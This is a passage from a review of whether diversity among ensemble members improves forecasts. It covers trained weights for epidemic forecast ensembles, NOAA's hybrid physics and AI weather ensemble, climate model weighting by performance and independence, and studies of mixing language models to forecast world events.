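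The studies give some support for choosing members by how well they work as a group, but little for choosing them because their methods differ. A direct test would be to apply group selection to the European data over a longer period and check whether the chosen members' errors were less correlated.

### Weights trained on past scores

Hubs can also keep many members and give more weight to those with better records. Ray and colleagues tested this approach for the US Hub. Each week, they selected the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and set each model's weight in proportion to:

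exp(−θ × relative WIS)

If θ is 0, the weights are equal. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a relative WIS of 1. The researchers chose the value of θ that would have given the ensemble the best recent score.

They developed the method on forecasts up to April 2021, then tested it, without changing it further, on new forecasts until March 2022. The table compares the trained ensembles with equally weighted ones.

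| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, during development | Better | Better |
| United States, new forecasts | Better | Worse |
| Europe, new forecasts | Worse | Worse |

The reversal for US cases shows that a test on the development data can be very misleading. Ray and colleagues think that deaths were easier to forecast because a rise in cases gives early warning of a rise in deaths. A few models, including UMass-MechBayes, used the available information well throughout, and the trained ensemble gave them more weight. Cases had no such early indicator, and the leading models often just extended the recent trend, so giving them more weight made the ensemble overshoot more at peaks.

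The pattern of the Delta wave recurred with Omicron in January 2022. The JHUAPL-Bucky model was one of the few to capture the start of the wave, but it overshot near the peak, just as the trained ensemble began to give it more weight. The best weights for each week, calculated in hindsight, were only weakly related to the next week's.

In a later analysis, limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight greatly improved the case forecasts, and the Hub adopted a limit of 30%. But the researchers chose this limit after seeing the results, so its benefit on new data was uncertain.

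In Europe, about half of the models covered only a few countries. Many of the ten selected models were therefore missing in any given country, so some ensembles had only a few members. The missing models may explain the poor European results as much as the weights do.

None of these weights account for similarity between models. Ray and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and including one summary forecast from each group, but they didn't test this.

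Trained weights have since had mixed results for influenza as well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method with the 30% limit to three seasons of FluSight forecasts, training means and medians on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table gives each version's WIS relative to the plain median, so values below 1 are better.

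| Trained ensemble | US, 2022–23 | US, 2023–24 | US, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
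| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In each column, at least one version beat the plain median, but every version did worse than it at least once. Choosing the best version has the same problem as choosing the best model. The best national version in 2022–23, the four-week median, was 11% worse than the plain median the next season. The six-week median, which was best in 2023–24, was 8% worse than the plain median in 2024–25.

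The two-week and six-week medians were 2–3% better than the plain median, averaged over the six columns. The means were riskier, with national scores two to four times as bad in the first season. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the plain median may remain the better choice until one trained version wins more consistently, which is another case of the forecast combination puzzle.

### Members that help at different times

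A model's value to an ensemble can change during an outbreak, which may be why fixed labels and recent scores predict that value poorly. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) reran the UK Health Security Agency's models, six for COVID-19 admissions and five for influenza, for every week of the winter and scored every possible group of three. They then estimated how much each model raised or lowered the groups' scores at each point in the season.

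One of the influenza models, a cubic regression, tends to forecast that growth or decline will continue at a roughly exponential rate. It did the most harm around the peak, when growth was about to stop. Models that forecast little change, such as a random walk, were useful then.

Two groups of three models gave the best trade-offs between predicting the number of flu admissions and predicting whether they would rise or fall. Both groups contained the random walk and a model based on growth rates in past seasons, whose prediction intervals were probably too wide. The third model in each group often had rather narrow intervals. The models' overconfidence and underconfidence may therefore have offset each other, as in Kim and colleagues' simulation of marginal contributions.

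One agency built all these models, and most use the same statistical software. A hub that labelled models mechanistic or statistical would probably have given nearly all of them the same label, yet they behaved differently enough to be useful together. However, Kennedy and colleagues identified the best groups after a single winter had ended, so the same groups might not do best in another.

If a model's value depends on the phase of the epidemic, its weight in the ensemble could too. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) tested this with 14 models and six ways of combining them, on 324 simulated outbreaks with different disease characteristics and patterns of public movement. The models' relative accuracy depended on how fast the disease was spreading, and an ensemble that adapted to this scored best,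 closely followed by a plain median.

On real COVID-19 data, the plain median did best. The simulated outbreaks all came from one program, so a rule that works well on them may not work well on a real epidemic, where behaviour and reporting can change in ways the program leaves out.

Béchade and colleagues found that the spread of the members' forecasts relative to their mean helped predict the size of the ensemble's error. Diversity in predictions can therefore help users judge how far to trust a forecast, even when it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

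## Did diversity improve weather and climate forecasts?

Weather services often build an ensemble by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting conditions grow during the forecast, so the spread of the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs such an ensemble, the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), four times a day. One of its 31 members starts from NOAA's best estimate of the current weather, and the other 30 from altered versions of that estimate. A multi-model ensemble combines different models instead, often with many runs of each.

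Combining models usually also increases the number of ensemble members. A multi-model ensemble may therefore outperform the single-model ensembles it combines because its models make different errors, or only because it has more members.

### More runs or more models

Suppose each member's error has two parts, leaving aside what no forecast could predict. The part from the model has a variance of 40 and is the same for every run of that model. The part from the starting conditions has a variance of 60 and is independent across runs.

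| Ensemble | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 100 |
| 2 runs of one model | 70 |
| 1 run of each of two models, with uncorrelated model errors | 50 |
| 31 runs of one model | 41.9 |
| 62 runs of one model | 41.0 |
| 31 runs of each of two models, with uncorrelated model errors | 21.0 |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.8 between the model errors | 37.0 |

In a very small ensemble, the number of runs matters a lot. Adding one run of a second model lowers the variance from 100 to 50, but adding a second run of the first model instead would lower it to 70. Once a model has 31 runs, adding more barely helps, and adding a second model helps a lot only if its errors differ from the first model's.

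The number of members also affects the scores of a perfectly calibrated ensemble, in which the outcome behaves like one more draw from the members' distribution. If that distribution has variance σ² and the ensemble has n members, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is σ²(1 + 1/n). The expected CRPS shrinks in the same proportion as n grows. Going from 20 members to 30 lowers both by 1.6%, as does going from 31 to 62. NOAA's *NAEFSv7 EMC Science Brief* (2023) attributes significant improvements to an increase from 20 to 30 members.

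DelSole, Nattala and Tippett (2014), in *Skill improvement from increased ensemble size and model diversity*, proposed a way to separate the two explanations. They first use information theory to test whether a combination is significantly better than a single forecast. They then test whether the improvement comes mainly from averaging out noise or from new predictable signals.

A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of more runs can be separated from the benefit of different models. Suppose the mean of ten runs of one model has a correlation of 0.76 with the outcomes. Forecasters can use the differences between the runs to estimate the noise in that mean, and then calculate how much additional runs would help. If the noise in one run has the same variance as the model's signal, more runs of that model could raise the correlation to 0.80 at most. If 100 runs from ten models reach 0.85,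 the other models must have supplied something that the first one lacked.

DelSole and colleagues applied their procedure to hindcasts, or forecasts for past periods, from the North American Multimodel Ensemble, a seasonal forecasting project described by Kirtman, Min and colleagues (2014) in *The North American Multimodel Ensemble*. The hindcasts were of El Niño and the related swings in the climate of the tropical Pacific. The ensemble's advantage over the individual models was substantially greater than its size could explain, and was more consistent with the models adding new signals. This is good evidence that different models contained different useful information, though only for one phenomenon. It doesn't show which differences between the models mattered.

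### NOAA's hybrid ensemble

In December 2025, NOAA began running a hybrid ensemble operationally that combines the 31 physics-based members of GEFS with 31 AI members. The AI members are versions of Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which NOAA trained further on its own estimates of past weather and on data from ECMWF. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI members use the same altered starting conditions as GEFS and different sets of model parameters saved during training. Together, the AI members need only about 9% of the computing resources that GEFS needs at the same resolution.

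Wang, Cui and colleagues report that the hybrid consistently outperforms both of its halves for all major atmospheric fields, including temperature and wind near the ground. Their measures included the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean. NOAA is a little more cautious in its announcement, carried in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, referring to "most major verification metrics".

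Hurricane intensity is an exception. The hybrid ensemble predicts hurricane tracks better than GEFS does, but it predicts intensity worse. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models tend to make tropical cyclones too weak. If the physics-based members underestimate a storm's winds by 5 knots on average and the AI members by 25, the mean of an equal mix is 15 knots too low. Averaging can't beat the better group because both err in the same direction.

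Neither Wang and colleagues' summary nor the announcement gives the size of the hybrid's advantage, so it is hard to judge how much of it comes from diversity. Doubling the number of members would by itself improve the CRPS by about 1.6% if the ensemble were well calibrated, so a larger improvement would need another explanation. NOAA could control for ensemble size by comparing GEFS with a smaller hybrid of 16 physics-based and 15 AI members.

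NOAA's accounts of the AI half also differ. Wang and colleagues call its performance comparable to GEFS's, while NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that it provides an extra day of useful forecasts. If the AI half is much more accurate than GEFS, the hybrid could beat GEFS mainly because half of its members are better. The hybrid's advantage over the AI half would then be the stronger evidence that the two halves complement each other.

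The forecasts in NOAA's hybrid take their starting conditions from the same source, which limits how different their errors can be. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe a World Meteorological Organization project that compares forecasts from weather centres around the world. In one part of the project, centres ran their models from ECMWF's starting conditions instead of their own, which made all the physics-based models more accurate. For temperatures about 5.5 km up, the typical error of the German weather service's model became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's model. Much of the difference between forecasts can therefore come from their starting conditions.

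*Understanding Similarities and Differences …* (2025) compares a test version of the AI half with GEFS over the United States, using only two forecasts, one from winter and one from summer. The two ensembles' errors changed in similar ways over 16 days. Maps of where each ensemble's members disagreed had a correlation of about 0.8. This correlation measures whether the ensembles were uncertain about the same places, but they could still have erred in opposite directions there.

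Averaging helped the AI ensemble less than it helped GEFS. After the first two or three days, the GEFS mean was consistently more accurate than the GEFS run from unaltered starting conditions. The AI mean was often only as accurate as the AI run from unaltered conditions, or less accurate. A few AI members were also closest to the truth far more often than the rest, so equal weights may suit an AI ensemble less well. Two forecasts are too few to show whether either pattern is typical.

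### Two European models and a British one

Mixing AI with physics doesn't guarantee diversity in errors. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, tested this with three ensembles:

- MOGREPS-UK, the UK Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble for Britain, with 18 members
- IFS, ECMWF's physics-based global ensemble, with 50 members
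- AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, with 50 members that developers trained to minimise the CRPS

The forecasts were for temperatures at UK weather stations one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. Each two-model blend was a linear pool that gave 80% of the weight to the more accurate model and 20% to the other. MOGREPS-UK was the most accurate single model one to four days ahead, but both ECMWF models were more accurate at five days.

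| Blend | Members | Diversity term two days ahead, as a share of the blend's CRPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS | 68 | 12% | Similar to the blend with IFS |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | 68 | 11% | Similar to the blend with AIFS-CRPS |
| IFS and AIFS-CRPS | 100 | 9% | Worse than the others at almost all lead times |

The blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS beat the better of the two models at every lead time, even on the first day, when the AI model was clearly less accurate. But blending MOGREPS-UK with a second physics-based model instead worked about as well. The blend of ECMWF's two models did worst, although it combined AI with physics and had the most members. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues point out that AIFS-CRPS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF created with IFS. The Met Office developed MOGREPS-UK separately.

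The diversity term in the table comes from a version of the ambiguity decomposition for the CRPS. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂, it is:

CRPS of the blend = w₁ × CRPS₁ + w₂ × CRPS₂ − w₁w₂C

Here C is the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, summed over all temperatures. It is zero if the forecasts are identical.

Suppose one model is certain of 4 °C, the other is certain of 9 °C, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. C is then 5, so the diversity term is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.8. If the outcome is 5 °C, the models score 1 and 4, their weighted average is 1.6, and the blend scores 0.8. If the outcome is 3 °C, the models score 1 and 6, their weighted average is 2.0, and the blend scores 1.2. Both times the blend improves on the average member by 0.8, the diversity term, although both models were too warm the second time. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues link a large diversity term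 to errors of opposite signs, but for given weights it depends only on the distance between the forecasts.

The differences in diversity were also too small to explain much. If the members' weighted average score had been the same in every blend, raising the diversity term from 9% to 12% would have lowered the CRPS by only 2.7%. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues attribute most of the differences between the blends to the members' accuracy. MOGREPS-UK was the best model for most of the period tested, and the blends that contained it gave it 80% of the weight for the first four days. The comparison is therefore consistent with a benefit from diversity but doesn't isolate it. A better test would replace one member with an equally accurate one whose errors were less like the other member's.

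Shared ancestry may not be the only reason the two ECMWF models were alike. The researchers took both sets of forecasts at the same coarse resolution, about 25 km, and adjusted them for station height with the same fixed formula. For MOGREPS-UK, they used a 2 km grid and a local adjustment. These choices could have given the ECMWF forecasts some shared errors that did not come from the models.

Mixing in MOGREPS-UK may have helped partly by diluting a bias that a user could have subtracted. Three days ahead, both ECMWF models and their blend tended to be too warm, and the researchers did not correct the individual forecasts before comparing the three blends. In a separate experiment, correcting AIFS-CRPS and the Met Office's global ensemble before blending them with equal weights made the blend more accurate, and correcting the blend itself improved it further.

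Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used scores from the same months in which they tested the blends to decide which model got the larger weight, so the blends had some advantage from hindsight. The advantage is probably small for the first four days, when MOGREPS-UK was consistently ahead, since earlier data would likely have led to the same choice. It may matter more on the fifth day, when the order changed. The weights in their most accurate blend, 50% for MOGREPS-UK, 30% for IFS and 20% for AIFS-CRPS, also reflected the models' measured accuracy.

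Ensemble size is again part of the explanation. MOGREPS-UK has only 18 members, and adding 50 other members with a combined weight of 20% smooths its forecast. In a well-calibrated ensemble, this would lower the CRPS by about 1.8% even if all 68 members came from the same model.

### Errors that AI models share

AI models from different centres can also resemble each other. Garg and colleagues compared ten AI models, all trained mainly on ERA5. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe a project to which weather centres contributed six AI models, five of them trained mainly on ERA5. Most of those six drift towards temperatures that are too low as the forecast gets longer. The physics-based models have more varied biases. Most are steady, but one cools substantially and two warm slightly. Biases are therefore more likely to cancel in a mixture of physics-based models than in a mixture of these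 AI models.

The German weather service's AI model is the only one whose temperature bias stays stable, and it learned from a different reconstruction of past weather. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suspect that the others drift because ERA5, the reconstruction they learned from, differs systematically from the more recent data used in the last stage of their training. But the German model's errors also grew faster, because its developers trained it only on forecasts three hours ahead. Its different training set may still have made it useful in an ensemble.

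A physics-based model can pick up an AI model's errors. Canada's weather service continually steers a physics-based model towards the large-scale weather patterns in its AI forecast. The steered model is more accurate than the physics-based model alone, but it has the same cooling drift as the AI model, so averaging the two would not remove the drift. This is a different kind of "hybrid" from NOAA's, in which the AI and physics-based members run separately.

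AI ensembles may also have a fault that doesn't show up in scores for single places. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained an AI model to forecast sea levels at eight places on the US East Coast. Its CRPS was better than that of random draws from past years at every place, but its forecasts of how sea levels at different places vary together were worse than those draws. That would matter to an emergency planner who needs to know how likely several ports are to flood at once.

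Howard and Barnes then compared kinds of ensemble on a simplified model of the atmosphere. They divided each ensemble's skill at forecasting joint patterns by its skill at forecasting single locations. With equal spread, the ratio was 0.91 for a physics-based ensemble and 0.75 for an AI model that generates random forecasts. It was at most 0.58 for an AI model that makes a single forecast from each set of starting conditions. NOAA's AI members are roughly similar to this last kind, although they also vary the model's parameters. Physics-based members might therefore add joint patterns that AI members lack, but neither NOAA's published summary nor the UK test measures this.

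### Different wiring, same data

Real weather models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences help. In *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing*, Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of these differences by training many reservoir computers on the same data with the same settings. A reservoir computer is a neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only its output. The networks differed only in their random connections.

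Most of their tests used the Hénon map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences:

x(t + 1) = 1 − 1.4x(t)² + 0.3x(t − 1)

Each network forecast the next value, then used that forecast as input to predict the one after it. Among 100 networks, the largest error was almost 100 times the smallest. The mean of their forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts and nearly as accurate as the best one. Giving more weight to networks with smaller errors in earlier tests made the mean more accurate still.

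The researchers also explained why the errors cancel. After one step, the networks' errors pointed in all directions. A chaotic system stretches small differences along certain directions and shrinks them along others. After about ten steps, the forecasts lay along a line through the true value, with up to 65 times as much spread along the line as across it. Some forecasts were ahead of the true value and others behind it, so their mean was close to it. After more steps, the forecasts spread so far that the line became a curve, and the mean fell beside the curve, at a value the system never takes.

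Random connections alone were enough to create useful diversity in errors within a single family. But the experiment favoured averaging, because the networks learned from nearly exact data and started from nearly exact values. Weather models share errors in their observations and leave out some of the same processes, and random differences between models can't cancel the resulting errors.

Even here, across ensembles of 10 to 320 networks, doubling the number of members cut the typical error by less than the 29% expected if errors were independent. Estevez Moya and colleagues think a few extremely inaccurate networks are the reason, though they say the question needs more analysis. A small shared error could have a similar effect. With an error correlation of only 0.01, going from 160 members to 320 would cut the typical error by 10% instead of 29%.

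### Why climate projections are hard to check

Weather forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. The UK test covered three winter months and supplied roughly 10,000 outcomes for each lead time, although nearby stations and consecutive days are not independent. A projection of the average climate in 2081–2100 has a single outcome, which will come too late to help choose between current models. The projection also assumes a path of greenhouse gas emissions. If actual emissions differ, an error in the projection doesn't show that the model was wrong.

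Cressie and colleagues explain that a climate model that matches past observations may not predict the future well. For example, two models might each reproduce past warming of 1 °C, one by assuming two units of net heating and 0.5 °C of warming per unit, and the other by assuming one unit of heating and 1 °C per unit. If both then assume four units of heating in the future, the first projects 2 °C of warming and the second projects 4 °C. Researchers couldn't tell from the models' past performance which projection was better, and averaging the two would give 3 °C without showing whether either was right.

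Early weighting methods could reduce an ensemble's diversity. In 2002, Giorgi and Mearns proposed giving a model more weight for matching observations and for agreeing with the other models. Cressie and colleagues note that this method and those based on it ignore the dependence between models. A large family of related models can pull the consensus towards its own results, and its members would then gain weight for being close to that consensus.

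### Weighting by performance and independence

Reto Knutti, Jan Sedláček and colleagues published a method in 2017 that lowers the weights of similar models instead. The weight of model i is proportional to:

exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] / {1 + Σ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²]}

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's simulation of the past and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all the other models. The numerator is larger for models whose simulations are closer to the observations. The denominator is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and close to 3 for one of three near-copies, so the three copies together count about as much as one model.

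The user must choose two parameters, σ_D and σ_S. σ_D determines how strongly the weights favour models that match observations, and σ_S determines how close two models must be to count as similar. In an invented example, an ensemble has three related models and one unrelated model. The related models are each 0.5 from the observations and 0.2 from each other. The unrelated model is 0.6 from the observations and 1.5 from each of the others. With equal weights, the three related models would have 75% of the total weight.

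| σ_D | σ_S | Family's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Very large | 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 82% |

A small σ_D gives most of the weight to the family, because its models match the observations slightly better. A very large σ_D removes the effect of performance, and the family counts for little more than the single unrelated model. The correction for similarity nearly disappears at both extremes of σ_S. If σ_S is too small, even closely related models count as independent. If it is too large, all four models count as similar, so the correction lowers all four weights by about the same factor.

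The formula uses the distance between simulations, not the correlation between their errors, so it can't distinguish simulations that are similar because they share code from those that are similar because they are accurate. It may therefore penalise independent teams for reaching the same correct answer.

### Tests with a model standing in for reality

Because nobody can observe the future climate, researchers test such weights by treating one model as if it were the real world. They use its simulation of the past as the observations and calculate weights for the other models. They then check whether the weighted ensemble comes closer than the unweighted one to the chosen model's simulated future, and repeat the test with other models as the chosen one. In a 2019 review, Gab Abramowitz and colleagues recommended testing weights on data not used to set them.

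Lukas Brunner and colleagues ran such a test in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020). They treated models from the older CMIP5 generation as the truth and weighted the CMIP6 models. Weighting improved the skill of the projections by about 17% on average. For very high emissions, weights based on real observations lowered the mean warming projected for the end of this century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, mainly because some of the models that warm the most matched past observations less well.

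The 17% combines the effects of weighting models by performance and by independence, so it doesn't show how much the independence weighting contributed. Because performance drove the change in projected warming, this study is better evidence for weighting by performance than by diversity.

Related models can also make the test too easy. If the ensemble contains a close relative of the model standing in for reality, it will match that model's past, get a large weight and then match its future. Researchers can leave out known relatives, but all climate models share some assumptions. If every model omits the same process, each will still look realistic when compared with another. A successful test therefore shows that past performance helps predict differences between models, but not that the models together are right about the future.

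Many researchers still weight climate models equally. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes growing evidence that this isn't the best choice and reports that weighting models by their performance and their dependence on one another has shown promise in specific applications. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used observations to narrow its ranges for global temperature, ocean heat and sea level. Similar constraints are harder to establish for rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extreme weather, and researchers have not agreed on a general method.

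## Does mixing language models improve forecasts of world events?

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. The outcomes weren't yet known, so no model could have seen them in training. However, 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. The result also doesn't show that mixing the models helped, since one model alone might have done as well.

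AI forecasting has improved a lot since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, combines questions from prediction platforms with questions generated from data series. The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models, and another model reviews their reasoning and makes the final forecast. The institute doesn't say how well the system would do with only one model, so the system's success is weak evidence that mixing models helps.

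Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperform individual AI systems on the platform Metaculus.

### Averaging yes-or-no forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, all forecasts err in the same direction. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. Errors on a single question therefore can't cancel the way they can when forecasts of a number fall on both sides of the outcome.

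Averaging can still improve the Brier score, because squaring penalises large errors heavily. Suppose two models give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, and the squared error of their average is 0.0625. If their errors are reversed on the next question, each model has a mean squared error of 0.085 over the two questions, and their average forecast beats both. If the same model is better every time, averaging only makes its forecasts worse, so a mixture helps only when its models do badly on different questions.

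### How alike are the models' errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026), Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The paper reports an effective number of models of about 1.3, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.18.

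Even so, averaging the three models' forecasts would have helped. The paper doesn't report a score for this average, but its figures for each model's score, bias and correlations are enough to calculate it.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 |
| Average of the three models (calculated) | 0.150 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 |

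Averaging the three models' forecasts would have beaten the best model by about 7%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the three amount to a single forecaster with noise. All three models also overestimated the probability of events, by 11 percentage points on average. Subtracting that shared bias would have lowered the score to about 0.138, a slightly larger improvement than averaging would have given.

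Unpredictable outcomes account for part of the correlation, as in the earlier example of two forecasters with independent noise. If nobody could have done better than the Metaculus community, the unpredictable part of each error would have a variance of about 0.084, and models with otherwise independent errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. The observed correlation was 0.77, which suggests that the models also shared avoidable errors. They may have lacked the same news, because they saw only each question's title and background.

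Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, citing Mannes and colleagues' *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*. That range can't apply to these questions. By the earlier formula, the error variance of a large crowd's average is about ρ times that of one member. If the community's Brier score of 0.084 came from people with a correlation of 0.3, each of them would have scored about 0.28, worse than always answering 50%. If the typical person had scored 0.12, the correlation would have been about 0.7, not far below the models'. This is a rough estimate, since Metaculus takes a median that favours recent forecasts, but it suggests that the models were much less unusual than the comparison implies.

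The models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. On 27% of the questions, all three were extremely confident and right. Leaving these out raised the average correlation only slightly, to 0.78. The models are also several generations old, so their correlations may not hold for current ones.

### Choosing a team of five

Aitchison and colleagues (June 2026) asked how to divide five forecasts among five newer models. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems and allowed at most three forecasts per model, which leaves 101 possible teams. On their scoring scale, always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

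The best team used four of the five models. The last column of the table shows each model's replaceability.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned for forecasting | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its predictions differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions, so removing either one would barely hurt the ensemble's performance. Removing both might hurt it more. Mixing those two in any proportion gained at most 0.6 points over the better one, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points.

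The pattern fits the view that diversity in errors matters, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. A single question could account for all of Grok 4's advantage. If Grok 4 gave the actual outcome a probability of 80% and every other model gave it 5%, including Grok 4 would raise the team's forecast from 5% to 20%. That would add 200 points to the team's score on that question, or about 1.8 points to its average over all 113.

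The design also favoured mixed teams. The paper says that the best team of five forecasts never puts all of them on one model, but no team could, because each model was limited to three of the five. The researchers also ran each model three times and used the average wherever a team included that model. The winning team of five forecasts therefore drew on 12 runs, while a team of two models drew on six. All four researchers work at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems.

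### More models and learned weights

A larger study gives clearer evidence that mixing helps, although the gains are modest. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ForecastBench forecasts that 70 models made between July 2024 and June 2026. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group having answered the same questions. In each group, they set aside the most accurate model and tested whether any two of the others, combined, could match its accuracy.

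| Result for 1,121 pairs | Plain mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as both members | 66% | 96% |
| At least as accurate as the group's best model | 6% | 28% |
| Groups with at least one pair that matched the best model | 8 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The plain mean of two models' forecasts was usually at least as good as either model alone, but rarely as good as the strongest model available. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used test scores to pick out the successful pairs from an average of about 70 per group. Larger teams added little. The number of groups with a successful team was 11 for pairs, 12 for teams of three, and 11 again for teams of four and of five.

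Learned weights can help for reasons other than diversity. Peng and colleagues didn't require the weights to add up to one, so weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would turn two forecasts of 50% into a forecast of 40%. This corrects models that overestimate how often events happen. A control experiment indicated that correcting each model separately would not generally explain the gains. But the researchers split the questions at random instead of by date, so the weights could have been learned from events that happened after the ones used to test them.

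Douven's results show that an improvement from learned weights can be misleading. He asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for forecasts without web search. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, and learned weights lowered this to 0.241. Douven concludes that the weights exploited differences between the models' errors. However, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, achieving seven-eighths of the same improvement.

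Douven also found a formula that uses only two models and scored 0.243 on the same questions. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability. The result always lies between 27% and 73%, which rules out the confident mistakes that hurt the plain mean. As further evidence for diversity, Douven reports a correlation of 0.48 between the size of a model's weight and how independent its errors were, but with 15 models this could easily be chance.

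### Can one model supply the diversity?

Running several models costs more than asking one model several times. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026), Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič tested both approaches using 15 small and medium-sized models without web access. The models answered 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time it answered a question.

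Making the answers more varied didn't help much either. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, more than quadrupled the spread of its answers but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most. Giving each member of a five-model team a different template for breaking down the problem lowered the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of prompt tested. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but left their shared error unchanged.

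Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, with an error 6.6% lower than teams that each used a single model. Still, none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the team's error correlated at 0.98 with its members' average error and hardly at all with how similar their errors were. The models differed so much in accuracy that choosing accurate ones mattered far more than choosing different ones. This result may not hold for leading models of similar accuracy, or for future events.

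A model's forecast also depends on the evidence it reads. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected results from four web search services every two days for 150 questions that opened in September 2026, and gave the same saved results to four recent models. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. The plain mean of the four models was only about as accurate as the best one, and every model was less accurate than the market price.

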